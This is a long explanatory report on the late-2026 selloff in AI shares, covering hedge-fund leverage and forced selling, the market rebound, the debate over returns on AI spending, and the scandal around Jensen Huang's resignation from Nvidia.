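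Rebecca Patterson, an economist and investor, wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' analysis that the election was a major cause of the crash but not the only one. Patterson attributed Wednesday's rally to relief at a clear result, and said that on Thursday investors took in what the ballot measures and the winning candidates could mean for AI. Eight large companies with a stake in AI, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Apple, made up more than a third of the S&P 500's value at the end of October, so their falls pulled down the index and hurt everyone who held it.

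Patterson then asked whether the sellers had changed their minds about AI companies or needed cash. An investor who expects fewer data centers may avoid the stocks for years, but a fund selling to meet a margin call stops once it has raised the money. Patterson expected that kind of selling to last for days or weeks.

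## Forced selling by hedge funds and the rebound that followed

Hedge funds, which are private funds for institutions and wealthy people, often bet on falling prices as well as rising ones. A manager who has borrowed money may have to sell after a loss, even if their view of AI hasn't changed.

Suppose a fund has $100 of its own and borrows $200 to buy $300 of shares, three times its capital. If prices fall 10%, the shares are worth $270. The fund still owes $200, so its capital has shrunk to $70 and its leverage has risen to almost 3.9 to one. To get back to three to one, it has to cut its holdings to $210 by selling $60 of shares, twice the $30 it lost.

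For a fund with capital $E$, leverage $L$ and a fractional price fall $x$, the holdings after the fall are $LE(1-x)$ and the capital is $E(1-Lx)$. The fund may hold $L$ times that capital, and the difference is what it must sell:

$$S = L(L-1)\,x\,E$$

A fund without debt ($L = 1$) sells nothing. If a fund starts with $100 of capital and its holdings fall 10%, it sells $20 of assets if it is leveraged two to one and $120 if it is leveraged four to one.

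The sale of $60 does little harm if other investors are ready to buy. It does much more harm when many funds own the same shares, because the most likely buyers are then selling too. If their combined sales push the price down by 5% more, the fund in the example loses another $10.50 and has to sell another $21 of shares. The spiral can continue until prices attract buyers who don't depend on borrowed money. It can also spread, since a fund that needs cash may sell whatever it can quickly, including shares unrelated to the original loss.

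Leverage can also speed up a boom or a rebound, because after a 10% rise the same fund could buy another $60 of shares without exceeding three to one.

### Situational Awareness in July

The hedge fund Situational Awareness went through such a spiral in July. Its founder, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher in his mid-20s, named it after his 2024 essay predicting human-level AI within years. The fund had gathered well over $20 billion in about two years, as Zuckerman, Rudegeair and Gardizy (2026) reported in *Citadel Buys Situational Awareness’s Stock Portfolio After Big Losses in AI*, and other investors followed its trades closely. It returned 439% in the first half of 2026, according to 李's *AI“神童”折戟华尔街*, which draws on the Financial Times and CNBC.

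Aschenbrenner had used bank loans to enlarge the fund's bets. The fund owned SanDisk, the South Korean memory maker SK Hynix, Bloom Energy and the neocloud Nebius, and all four plunged in July. When lenders demanded more cash, the fund had to find new investors or sell. It opened emergency talks on Wednesday 29 July, and within 24 hours Citadel, a much larger hedge-fund firm, had agreed to buy about $16 billion of the fund's listed shares. Millennium, another large hedge-fund firm, had also bid.

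Zuckerman and colleagues found that Citadel bought only the shares that Situational Awareness had financed with debt. Situational Awareness survived and kept a stake of about $5 billion in Anthropic. Shares of the companies in its portfolio rose after the news broke, presumably because investors no longer expected $16 billion of hurried sales. Stenlund (2026) wrote in *Hedgefondjätten köpte rivalens aktier till reapris* that Citadel had bought at a discount and that the deal contributed much to its gain of nearly 6% for July.

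The selling went well beyond one fund. Hedge funds made their largest three-day cut in leverage since November 2022 that week, according to 中财网's *华尔街2020最大AI风格轮动爆发 拥挤风险全面暴露* (2026). A Goldman Sachs basket of bets on momentum shares, those that have recently risen most, had its worst month since November 2000, as 鲍 noted in *黑色7月”以“两连涨”收尾，“AI交易”见底了吗？*. Several software shares that investors had been betting against rose at the same time, a typical sign that funds are reducing both their bets on shares and their bets against them, because closing a bet against a share means buying it.

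Leveraged exchange-traded funds, which offer small investors a multiple of an index's daily move, were shrinking too. These funds have to restore their leverage every day, so they sell when the index falls. Assets in South Korea's leveraged share funds dropped from $53 billion at their June peak to about $15 billion, although part of the drop came from falling prices and withdrawals.

Aschenbrenner's losses did not start the July decline. Investors were already questioning the returns on AI spending, and long-term bond yields had risen after a Federal Reserve meeting. Most shares were not affected, and an equal-weighted version of the S&P 500 set a record the same week. AI shares recovered all their losses by their October peak.

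### What hedge funds lost in October

Hedge funds were losing heavily again before the election. On 26 October, Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds suffer worst daily losses since Covid as tech rout deepens* reported their steepest daily losses since the pandemic market turmoil. Hedgeweek's *Crowded trades trigger widespread hedge fund losses* summarizes the best fund-by-fund figures, which come from Bloomberg. Value Aligned Research Advisors, an AI-focused fund, lost 33% in October. Whale Rock's flagship fund lost about 8%, and D1 Capital Partners' stock portfolio lost 4.4%.

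Multistrategy funds lost less, but their losses worried investors more. These funds divide their money among many trading teams, often with a lot of leverage, and rely on the teams' gains and losses offsetting one another. In October, Balyasny lost 3.4%, ExodusPoint 2.4% and Millennium 2.3%, while Citadel's main fund gained 1.7%. AI was only part of the reason for the losses, since political turmoil in Brazil and France and trouble in credit markets also hurt funds that month.

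Losses this large can lead funds to sell even without a margin call. Multistrategy firms set tight risk limits for their teams, and a team that loses too much has to reduce its positions. Clients can also withdraw money, and a manager who must return cash usually has to sell holdings to raise it. Walleye Capital was returning part of its investors' capital after its worst month since March 2020, and Millennium was withdrawing more than $1.5 billion from two outside managers that had lost money.

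### Who sold on 5 November

*Is the AI Trade Broken, or Did Hedge Funds Just Get Squeezed?* (Thoelcke, 2026) quotes Michael Ball, a macro strategist at Bloomberg News, who said investors were rebuilding positions on Wednesday 4 November, which made Thursday's opening "a sucker punch". His account helps explain why the heaviest selling came on Thursday, a day after the election result. Funds that had just added to their AI shares after a bad October had little room for another loss.

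The fullest data on the selling come from Morgan Stanley's prime brokerage, which lends to hedge funds and handles their trades. In the first week of November, its clients cut their equity risk at the fastest pace in more than a decade, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds cut equity risk at fastest pace in a decade*. The data cover only the bank's own clients, but it is one of the largest prime brokers.

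Morgan Stanley measures both gross and net leverage. Gross leverage is the sum of a fund's bets on rising and falling shares, divided by its capital. Net leverage subtracts the bets on falling shares from the bets on rising ones before dividing, so it measures how much the fund stands to lose if the whole market falls. Among US funds that make both kinds of bet, net leverage fell five percentage points in a single session, to 42%. Hedgeweek doesn't give the date of the session, but it was most likely 5 November.

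Falling prices alone would not have lowered net leverage that much. If every share had dropped 4.4%, as the S&P 500 did that day, a fund with net leverage of 47% would have ended at about 46%. The AI shares that funds owned probably fell further than the shares they were betting against, which would explain another point or two, but the rest of the drop must have come from trading.

Stock-picking managers led the selling in Asia. They cut technology holdings and added short positions, particularly in Taiwan and South Korea. Gross leverage at Asian funds fell three points to 124%, close to its low during the tariff turmoil of April 2025.

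These figures show that hedge funds sold quickly, but not that lenders forced them to. At leverage of 1.24, the formula above gives a forced sale of only about $3 per $100 of capital after a 10% fall, compared with $60 at leverage of 3. The average Asian fund lost 1.5% in the first week of November, while the region's shares lost more than 5%. Averages can hide a few heavily indebted funds, as Situational Awareness was in July, but no such fund appears in Morgan Stanley's data or Bloomberg's returns for 5 November. Most of the selling by these funds was more likely due to risk limits and nervous managers than to margin calls.

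Thoelcke quotes a more dramatic account from Nishant Kumar, Bloomberg's chief hedge fund correspondent, who has covered the industry for 16 years. "I never saw a day like last week," Kumar said on Bloomberg's *Odd Lots* podcast, because funds with quite different strategies had all lost money together. That pattern fits the spread of selling from crowded shares to unrelated ones. Tesla's 10.86% fall on 5 November, reported in 金融界's *民主党拿下参众两院多数引发AI数据中心监管担忧，纳指跌5.52%* (2026), fits it too. Tesla fell more than Nvidia that day, and limits on data centers are a poor explanation for its fall.

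### The recovery, day by day

Share prices began to recover the next day. The closing levels below come from Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI selloff sparks market rout* (2026), the Associated Press's *US stocks rally and recover most of last week's losses* (2026) and Xinhua's *U.S. stocks rebound as CoreWeave reignites AI rally* (2026). The levels for 6 and 10 November are calculated from the next session's point changes.

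| Index | 5 November | 6 November | 9 November | 10 November | 11 November | Share of the 5 November loss regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 7,353.73 | 7,376.86 | 7,549.94 | 7,520.93 | 7,619.38 | 79% |
| Nasdaq composite | 24,315.00 | 24,579.43 | 25,253.14 | 25,065.88 | 25,466.19 | 81% |
| Dow Jones | 51,523.06 | 51,285.73 | 52,389.75 | 52,231.89 | 52,486.49 | 53% |

By Wednesday 11 November, all three indexes stood above their Election Day closes, despite the crash in between. But the Nasdaq had regained only about 35% of its fall since 6 October and was still nearly 8% below its record.

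Individual AI shares recovered unevenly. Micron lost 17.5% on 5 November, but its later daily changes compound to a full recovery by 11 November. Nvidia was still about 13% below its 4 November close. Its shares had fallen for two days after the board began investigating its chief executive, Jensen Huang, so most of that gap came from the investigation rather than the wider selloff. The indexes rose despite Nvidia's losses.

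### What the rebound shows

Ball thought the rebound was largely mechanical. Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. If the price rises instead, their losses grow until buying the shares back seems safer, and that buying raises the price further. Investors were also closing out puts, which are options to sell shares at a fixed price. Dealers who sell puts often protect themselves by selling the underlying shares, and they buy those shares back when the puts are closed out.

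Trading on Friday 6 November fits this account fairly well. The Nasdaq gained 1.1% while the Dow lost 0.5%, and some of Thursday's worst-hit shares rose the most, including Micron, which gained 5.1%, according to Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Adds 264 Points as Tech Stocks Rebound*. CoreWeave gained 6.3% even though reports that day suggested Microsoft would rent less from neoclouds, so its buyers were probably not responding to company news.

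Gina Hinojosa, the incoming governor of Texas, had said that data centers with permits could be finished, according to reports that Remsburg (2026) cites in *Why the AI Selloff Got It Wrong*. Her assurance removed one of the worst outcomes that investors had feared. Remsburg also quotes the newsletter editor Louis Navellier, who called Thursday's fall "machine selling, totally irrational", but Navellier sells stock recommendations and offered no trading data for the claim.

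On Friday, the Nasdaq also regained less than a fifth of what it had lost on Thursday. Most of the recovery came on Monday and Wednesday, and investors had ordinary reasons to buy on both days. On Monday 9 November, Brent crude oil fell 5.8% on hopes of progress with Iran, and several big companies reported strong profits. AMD jumped 13.3% after an analyst at the investment bank Oppenheimer upgraded the stock and forecast 185% growth in the company's data-center revenue in 2027. Kiplinger's *Dow Adds 1,104 Points Even as Nvidia Stock Sinks* credited bargain hunters with the day's gains.

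On Wednesday CoreWeave reported that its quarterly revenue had risen 168% from a year earlier to $3.66 billion, and it raised its forecast for the year. 정 (2026) reported in *뉴욕증시 일제히 상승⋯코어위브 호실적에 AI주 강세* that the company also expected about $9 billion in advance payments and deposits from customers over the next three months. That money would reduce its need for the expensive debt that had alarmed investors in October. CoreWeave's shares rose 24.7% and the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index 5.7%, although the company's quarterly loss had widened to $709 million.

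Borrowing was getting more expensive when AI shares rebounded, so cheaper borrowing can't explain the rebound. The October jobs report, published on 6 November, showed 165,000 new jobs where economists had expected 59,000, which made a rise in interest rates more likely. On Tuesday, core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, came in at 0.3% for the month against a forecast of 0.2%, according to 中新经纬's *美股收盘：三大股指集体下跌，英伟达两日累跌超9%* (2026). The ten-year Treasury yield passed 5%, and shares fell. By Wednesday, traders put the chance of a December rate rise at about 90%, yet AI shares climbed.

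Forced selling is much harder to separate from bargain hunting, because each sale needs a buyer. Citadel found bargains in July because Situational Awareness had to sell. A fast recovery therefore suggests that some sellers on 5 November accepted prices below what others thought the shares were worth, but it doesn't show whether they sold out of need or fear. The day-by-day pattern suggests that the end of hurried selling helped the rebound modestly on Friday and that good news helped more after that.

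The S&P 500 finished the week of 13 November up 2.5%, its biggest weekly gain since August, according to Altoona Mirror's *Street notches winning week after series of turbulent days* (2026). Hedge funds lost more than 3% in the week to 20 November, their worst weekly loss since April 2025, Hedgeweek reported in *Hedge funds suffer worst weekly losses since April 2025*. They therefore lost more that week than in the week of the crash itself.

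Several of the biggest funds still made a profit in November. Hedgeweek's *Point72, Millennium and Citadel post gains* gives Bloomberg's figures for the month, and the table compares them with the October figures.

| Fund | October | November | 2026 to the end of November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balyasny | −3.4% | +1.5% | −1.2% |
| Millennium | −2.3% | +0.9% | +6.6% |
| Citadel Wellington | +1.7% | +0.1% | +15.3% |
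| Quantedge | +7.2% | −9.4% | +45% |

In late November, hedge funds as a group bet more against momentum shares than on them for the first time since April 2025, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge funds turn bearish on momentum stocks as AI selloff deepens*. A margin call can force a fund to sell what it owns but not to bet on a further fall, so at least some managers had changed their minds about these shares.

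## Anthony Bozza's warning and the dispute over returns on AI spending

On 5 November, the day the Nasdaq lost 5.5%, the hedge fund manager Anthony Bozza warned a Morgan Stanley conference in Miami about the AI trade. Bozza founded Lakewood Capital Management in 2007 after working at the hedge fund SAB Capital Management and the private-equity firm KKR, according to the trade magazine Alpha. Lakewood managed about $3.1 billion in February 2024, and its largest disclosed holding around that time was the health insurer Cigna, according to Insider Monkey's *Hedge Fund* profile. The firm also bets against shares, so Bozza can profit when prices fall. He has named some of those bets in letters to clients, a practice Institutional Investor called extremely rare.

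Bozza is a value investor. Value investors estimate what a business is worth from the cash it can produce, and buy its shares only when the price is well below that estimate. This is different from buying shares just because their price is low relative to earnings. Fredberg, a fund manager quoted in The Brandes Center's *Value Investing in the High Tech Age* (2026), said his firm tries to separate the "optically cheap" from the "truly undervalued". The firm's large-company portfolios had held more technology than the usual value benchmarks for most of his 27 years there, so value investors don't necessarily dislike technology.

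Nvidia shows why the distinction matters. After the crash, the television host Jim Cramer called its shares a bargain at less than 12 times next year's earnings, as Thoelcke (2026) reported in *Wall Street's Loudest Voices Split on Whether the AI Trade Is Finished*. The shares had closed at about $182, so Cramer was assuming a profit of more than $15 a share. At half that profit, investors would have paid about 24 times earnings. The shares were a bargain only if Nvidia's customers could earn enough from its chips to keep buying them.

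### The "no-brainer" era

Few investors had needed to work this out during the boom. The Wall Street Journal described the change in *The Month That Rocked the AI Trade and Rewired Wall Street* (2026), which the Hindustan Times carried on 16 November. According to the article's summary, a frenetic stretch of trading had "halted the 'no-brainer' investing era". The summary also mentions an election-night reversal and a spy scandal at Nvidia.

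The phrase suits a trade in which, until October, investors had profited by holding on, without having to judge which companies would earn their money back. "Halted" leaves open whether that era could resume, and the article appeared just after a strong week for shares. Four days later, after another slide, the Journal's Lang and Goldfarb (2026) wrote more bluntly in *Anthropic's IPO Bust Deepens $4 Trillion AI Wipeout on Wall Street*: "The wheels are coming off the AI trade."

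### What the spending has to earn

A data center pays off only if it brings in enough cash, after electricity, staff and other running costs, to cover its price and a fair return on the money. If a company spends $K$ on machines that last $n$ years, and its investors require a yearly return of $r$, the cash it needs each year is

$$C = K\,\frac{r}{1-(1+r)^{-n}}$$

Banks use the same formula to set mortgage payments. The required return in the table is 10%, the top of Luke Lango's range for the hyperscalers' cost of capital. Equipment accounts for about 80% of a data center's cost, so the last column applies the formula to $592 billion, which is 80% of the roughly $740 billion that the four largest hyperscalers planned to spend in 2026.

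| Useful life of the equipment | Cash needed per year for each $100 spent | Cash needed per year for $592 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years | $23.00 | $136 billion |
| 5 years | $26.40 | $156 billion |
| 4 years | $31.50 | $187 billion |
| 3 years | $40.20 | $238 billion |

These totals give a sense of scale, but they somewhat overstate spending on AI because Amazon, for example, also buys warehouses and delivery equipment. OpenAI's revenue in late November and Anthropic's in the second quarter add up to an annual rate of about $96 billion. That is well short of $136 billion, and the two developers also have to pay their staff and many other costs out of it.

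The gap doesn't mean that the hyperscalers will lose money, because they have many other customers and use a lot of computing themselves. Amazon's cloud unit alone had annualized sales of $184 billion in the third quarter. But each year's construction adds to annual costs. If Big Tech spends $1 trillion on AI in 2027, as the technology analyst Dan Ives expects, that would add about $184 billion a year under the same assumptions, even if the equipment lasts six years.

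Howard Marks, co-founder of the investment firm Oaktree Capital, doubts that anyone can forecast the income from AI spending. Phillips (2026), in *Howard Marks*, reports a thought experiment from June in which people guess Anthropic's net earnings for 2036. Marks said he would bet that their guesses were "not within 50% of the truth". For that reason, he considers buying most AI shares closer to speculation than to analysis.

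Marks thought Anthropic and Nvidia would probably still be successful in five or ten years, and he considered the hyperscalers safer still because their older businesses produce so much cash. But a buyer who pays for ten years of rapid growth and gets five can lose money even if the company succeeds. Oaktree is best known for investing in debt, where lenders want to be repaid and gain little from a borrower's exceptional growth. That may make Marks more cautious than a typical buyer of shares.

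### How quickly chips lose value

The required earnings in the table depend heavily on how long the equipment lasts. Chips that last three years instead of six have to earn 75% more each year. The required return matters less than October's bond market might suggest. Raising it from 10% to 15%, roughly the yield on CoreWeave's bonds in mid-October, has about the same effect as shortening the equipment's life from six years to five. In either case, the equipment has to earn about $26.40 a year for each $100 spent.

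Michael Burry, the investor who bet against US mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, made the lifespan of AI chips central to his case against AI shares in 2025. Companies spread the price of a machine over the years they expect to use it, deducting part of it from each year's profit as depreciation. Suppose a $100 chip brings in $40 a year after running costs. If the company spreads the price over six years, it deducts about $17 a year and reports a profit of $23. If it uses three years, it deducts about $33 and reports only $7. A company that assumes six years for a chip that lasts three therefore overstates its early profits and has to recognize the loss later.

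Burry estimated that the big technology companies would understate depreciation by a total of $176 billion between 2026 and 2028 (Fortune, 2025). He thought this would inflate reported profits by 26.9% at Oracle, which rents out data centers. He had a stake in the argument, because his hedge fund, Scion, had bought options that would gain value if Nvidia's shares fell. He also compared Nvidia to Cisco, the network-equipment maker at the center of the dot-com bubble (Fortune, 2025). He was early, since Nvidia reached its record value about ten months later.

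Depreciation doesn't affect free cash flow, which falls by the full price of a chip when the company pays for it, whatever useful life its accountants assume. Investors who sold Alphabet and Amazon over their negative free cash flow in October were therefore already counting the full cost. Burry's objection applies more to investors who judge these companies by their share price relative to reported earnings.

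Rental prices are probably the best evidence of how long chips stay useful. An old chip can run for years, but its owner usually has to accept a lower rent because newer chips do more work for the same electricity. In Institutional Investor's *The AI Trade Has Lost Its Mania* of 24 November, Paul O'Brien, a trustee of the $14 billion Wyoming Retirement System, pointed to "rising rental prices for even old GPU chips", the graphics processors that run AI models. If customers pay more for old chips, a six-year life looks reasonable.

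Four days later, though, the investor Jordi Visser listed falling prices for rented computing among his reasons to expect lower inflation, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Jordi Visser on the December Fed pivot* (2026). O'Brien and Visser may have had different chips or periods in mind. High rents during a shortage are also a poor guide to what an old chip will earn once the data centers now under construction open. Local bans could support those earnings by limiting new competition.

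### OpenAI and the customers' money

The sceptics also ask where AI customers get the money to pay for computing. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, is the clearest case. The Next Web (November 2026) reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* that the company took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, but had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. That implies costs of about $20.9 billion, of which customers covered about 48%. The rest had to come from money OpenAI had raised from investors or lenders. The full loss was probably larger, because adjusted losses usually leave out some expenses, such as pay in shares.

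To break even at those costs, OpenAI would need revenue of about $84 billion a year. At the end of November its annualized revenue, the latest pace extended over a full year, was about $50 billion. That was roughly the same as two months earlier, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (December 2026) in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating*. OpenAI says it is "rapidly growing". Two flat months are weak evidence of a lasting slowdown at a company whose sales had nearly tripled in a year. Even with no further growth, OpenAI would take in $12.5 billion a quarter, and its quarterly loss would shrink to about $8.4 billion if costs stayed the same. But costs will probably rise because OpenAI is still adding computing capacity, so a longer pause in growth would make it more dependent on new funding.

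Investors also had to sort out how OpenAI counted its sales. In September, many news reports put its annualized revenue at $70 billion. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Axios, October 2026) cited sources who said that figure included the full value of sales made through partners. If a cloud company sells $100 of access to a model and keeps $30, the model's developer can report either $100 of revenue and a $30 cost, or $70 of revenue. Its profit is the same either way, but the first method makes its sales look much larger. Anthropic uses the first method, so a simple comparison of the two companies' revenue overstates Anthropic's sales relative to OpenAI's.

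The difference between OpenAI's and Anthropic's losses is too large for accounting to explain. In the first half of 2026, payments from customers covered about 96% of Anthropic's operating costs. The sceptics' claim that investors are paying for much of the demand for computing therefore fits OpenAI far better than Anthropic. A hyperscaler with contracts from both relies on investors to keep funding OpenAI, but much less so for Anthropic.

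Hedge Fund Alpha (2026) reported that Whitney Tilson, a former hedge fund manager, told an investing seminar in 2026 that OpenAI would never hold an IPO and might be worth close to nothing. Tilson edits newsletters at Stansberry Research, which benefits from striking predictions, and OpenAI's growth makes this one hard to accept. A company with $50 billion in yearly sales could cut its spending on new models, and a buyer might well pay a lot for its users. Those cuts would fall on computing, so its suppliers could still suffer badly.

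Some of the money passes between companies in the same supply chain. If a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a cloud company that spends it on the chipmaker's products, the chipmaker reports $10 billion in sales, but no outside customer has paid for anything yet. Unless the cloud company later finds paying tenants, the chipmaker may lose both its investment and a customer.

Alex Davis, chief executive of the investment firm Disruptive, criticized such "roundtrip" dealings in a letter to investors described by Fortune (2025). He complained that many AI businesses lacked enterprise customers and had no realistic way to raise their profit margins. He expected a "significant financing crisis" in speculative data centers, which developers build before they have tenants, as soon as 2027 or 2028. His warning covers only one part of the market, but it is more credible because he had little to gain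 from a general loss of faith in AI. His firm had just facilitated Nvidia's largest deal ever.

Lenders and investors became wary sooner than Davis expected. In early October 2026, the data-center operator AirTrunk and the power and data-center company SB Energy delayed or withdrew their IPOs, as Firmus did. By late November, investors had largely stopped buying new shares in neoclouds, and even Meta was paying more to borrow, according to Institutional Investor. Doubts about returns can be partly self-fulfilling, because higher financing costs can make a profitable project unprofitable.

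Brad Conger, chief investment officer of the investment firm Hirtle & Co., gave another reason for doubt in that article. Developers charge by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes, and token prices had fallen considerably. Conger thought this suggested that demand was not unlimited at any price. If a developer halves its price, customers have to use twice as many tokens to keep its revenue level. Lower prices do less harm when they come from cheaper computing, since the developer's costs fall too, but that doesn't help a company that bought its chips when computing was expensive. Conger said the spending would require "heroic assumptions" about revenue.

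### The case for buying

Dan Ives called the crash of 5 November a "golden buying opportunity", according to Insider Monkey's *Dan Ives' Top 10 AI Revolution Stock Picks* (2026). He accepted that the election could bring the peak in capital-spending growth forward from 2028 or 2029 to 2027, but he thought investors had priced technology shares, especially chipmakers, as though construction in the United States would stop. He expected $3 trillion to $4 trillion of AI spending over the next few years, and he compared the selloff to those during the pandemic and after the tariff announcement, when investors who bought had done well. Ives works at Yorkville Ives & Co. and has been so publicly bullish on AI that a lasting decline would hurt his reputation.

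His forecast also covers what companies will spend, which doesn't address the sceptics' doubts about what they will earn. Spending $4 trillion would be excellent for chipmakers while it lasted, but it could still be a poor investment for the companies that paid.

Many of the other optimists had money at stake. At the Sohn Queenstown conference, held during the selloff, fund managers recommended Nvidia and ASML, a maker of chipmaking machines, according to Hedgeweek's *Hedge fund managers back Nvidia, Disney and ASML*. Managers usually recommend shares they already own. Morgan Stanley, which had hosted Bozza and earns fees when clients trade and borrow, described the AI spending cycle as intact in its outlook for 2027, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Morgan Stanley's 2027 outlook* (2026). Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose hedge fund nearly collapsed in July, doubled down on his AI bet in a new 167-page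 letter but singled out one chip giant whose own technology could undo it, according to Duprey's *Wall Street’s AI Wunderkind Lost 67% in One Month* (2026).

The large investors in Institutional Investor's article, who choose funds and assets for pension plans and other clients, earn nothing from trading commissions, but they do own AI shares, if only through index funds. The headline conveys their view that the fundamentals had not changed. "I don't think a single fundamental part of the story has changed," Conger said of AI capital spending, but he thought the shares had been too expensive all along and blamed the earlier enthusiasm on "mania and animal spirits". He described investors leaving the riskiest companies in early October for chipmakers, then leaving chipmakers for the hyperscalers, and finally selling those as well.

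O'Brien was more positive. He saw no bubble yet because demand for computing remained strong, but he thought nobody could know when businesses would get real economic value from AI. That made it "impossible to have much confidence in prices", and he expected them to keep swinging widely. His position was close to Marks's, although he defended the AI trade and Marks criticized it.

David Sekera of Morningstar, which sells investment research, judged the leading AI companies separately from makers of commodity hardware. One company's memory chips can largely replace another's, so their price rises sharply in a shortage and falls once factories catch up. A company whose product is hard to replace has a better chance of keeping its profits. The distinction is useful because a memory shortage can end while demand for AI stays strong.

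Even the leading chipmakers are at risk if construction merely slows. For example, a cloud company with 100 racks of chips that expands by 40% one year and 20% the next would buy 40 racks in the first year and 28 (20% of 140) in the second. Its computing capacity would still grow, but its chip orders would fall by 30%. If it stopped expanding, it would buy only replacements. Chipmakers' profits could therefore shrink even if Ives is right that the build-out will continue.

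Skanda Amarnath, an economist at the research group Employ America, expected a sharper break. AI spending "tends to be more binary. It's on or off," he said on Bloomberg's *Odd Lots* podcast, in remarks that Thoelcke quotes. Amarnath noted that spending on technology hardware, software and industrial equipment sensitive to AI was close to 8% of US economic output. Housing or another industry could not quickly replace that much demand. He still called the period a boom and was warning about how it might end.

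Existing contracts make a sudden stop in spending in 2027 less likely. The Philippine Star's *The big bounce* (2026) reported in August that customers had already reserved most of the capacity Amazon planned to add in 2027 and a significant part of its capacity for 2028. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said then that the company had a "clear line of sight to strong financial returns". Jassy had an incentive to sound confident, and the reservations are firmer evidence than his forecast, provided customers have the money when payment is due.

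Timna Tanners, who analyzes metals and mining companies at the bank Wells Fargo, thought the spending already under way was "pretty sticky" and that the real test would come in 2028. Data centers account for only a mid-single-digit percentage of demand for most of the companies she covers, so she had less reason than a technology analyst to exaggerate or play down the build-out. If she is right, strong results in 2027 won't settle the dispute. Shareholders will have to decide whether to pay for those profits before they know what customers will order after their current contracts end.

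## The spy allegations and Jensen Huang's resignation from Nvidia

Nvidia missed most of the rebound after the 5 November crash because of a scandal around Jensen Huang, its co-founder and the only chief executive in its 33 years. On Sunday 8 November, Nvidia's board opened an investigation into reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted him. Huang resigned on 12 November and returned on 23 November.

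### What Huang admitted and what officials alleged

The allegations concern a businesswoman who in 2023 became managing director of Megaspeed International, a data-center company in Singapore, according to CBS News' *Timeline of a scandal*. Megaspeed was one of Nvidia's biggest customers in Southeast Asia. US officials told The New York Times that the Chinese government had recruited her and that she had been sharing information with Beijing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Board Opens Independent Investigation Into Reports CEO Jensen Huang Was Target* (2026). President Trump reportedly heard the findings about a year earlier and took no action. Nobody has proved that she was a spy or that Beijing gained any advantage through her. China called the allegations "baseless vilification and smearing".

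Huang admitted much less. In an email to employees on 8 November, which Nvidia published as *A Message to Our Company*, he wrote that he had been unfaithful to his wife, but he named nobody. He also wrote that he supported the investigation, would cooperate with it and was committed to protecting both Nvidia and national security. He did not admit to passing on secrets or to knowing of any link with Chinese intelligence. Nvidia said in a statement the same day that its board had confidence in Huang and no reason to believe that national security or company secrets had been compromised. He was "committed to continuing to lead" the company, according to ABC News' *NVIDIA announces investigation of CEO amid foreign intelligence target allegations* (2026).

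News organizations disagree about when the story broke. Steele (2026), in *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang resigns amid mounting scandals*, dates the first report to two weeks before the resignation and links to a New York Times article with the date 29 October in its URL. In the CBS timeline, the relationship became public less than a week before Huang resigned. The later date is more likely, because Huang and the board both responded on 8 November and probably would not have waited ten days. The date matters because a story published in October could have contributed to Nvidia's losses in the crash.

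### Four days to a resignation

On 10 November, Nvidia named Joon Kim, a former acting US attorney in New York, and his law firm to run the investigation. Trump, who had called Huang "an honorable guy", said that week that the FBI was looking into Huang's personal and business ties with the Megaspeed executive, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in wake of affair*.

Reports of relationships inside the company followed. *What Does Nvidia Have to Say About Jensen Huang?* (Wright, 2026) links to articles by The New York Times on 11 November and Reuters on 12 November. According to Steele, one of the reported relationships was with someone who answered directly to Huang. This matters to the company because a chief executive controls subordinates' pay and promotion, and Nvidia's board later cited his personal conduct as its reason for keeping him out. CBS News reported that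 the board had been preparing to remove him before he resigned.

On the morning of Thursday 12 November, Nvidia announced that Huang had resigned as president, chief executive and board member with immediate effect. A regulatory filing dates his departure to the day before, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Shares Slide 12.75% During CEO Transition as Indexes Rise* (2026). The company gave no reason. Colette Kress, its chief financial officer since 2013, became interim chief executive and kept her finance job. The board also appointed its first chair, Harvey Jones, who once ran the chip-design software company Synopsys, and began looking for a permanent successor inside and outside Nvidia.

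Kress knew the company's accounts and contracts well and could reassure investors about them, but it was less clear who would take over Huang's role in choosing products and dealing with governments. Huang remained Nvidia's fourth-largest investor, with about 3.61% of its shares, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in big blow to AI boom* (2026). That stake was worth nearly $150 billion, so he still had a strong interest in who ran the company.

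### What happened to the shares

Nvidia's shares fell more than 9% over 9 and 10 November, while the Nasdaq composite gained 2%. When the market opened on 12 November, Nvidia's shares dropped 14% by the Associated Press's count and 12% by NBC's, according to Inquisitr's *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia names Colette Kress interim CEO* (2026). Nvidia's market value fell below $4 trillion.

Small investors quickly returned, buying $110 million of Nvidia shares in half an hour, as 谢 (2026) reported in *英伟达对手公司大涨，散户30分钟抄底英伟达1.1亿美元*. The stock was down about 4% by midday and closed down 4.34% at $166.19, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close lower as Nvidia CEO exit rattles AI trade* (2026). The S&P 500 fell 0.35%, the Dow 0.36% and the Nasdaq 0.39%.

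Nvidia's competitors AMD and Broadcom rose 5.86% and 5.54%, because investors expected them to win orders if Nvidia faltered. "The demand for the chips is not going down," said Jed Ellerbroek, a portfolio manager at Argent Capital Management, who thought customers would switch to AMD's or Google's chips if those became better. The neocloud Nebius fell 16.84%, but it had just published its quarterly results.

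Even the small fall in the indexes was not all due to Huang. The ten-year Treasury yield rose to 5.1%, from 4.98% before a bond-market holiday, and Brent crude gained 3.3% after Trump played down the chance of a deal with Iran. Either change would normally lower share prices.

On Friday 13 November the S&P 500 fell about another 0.4%, judging by its 2.5% gain for the week. Nvidia lost 12.75% that week. By Monday the 16th, Elon Musk and a co-founder of Uber supported a campaign to bring Huang back, and more than 7,500 of its signatories identified themselves as Nvidia employees, according to Digital Journal's *Musk, Uber co-founder join call for Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia* (2026).

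### How one executive can move a market

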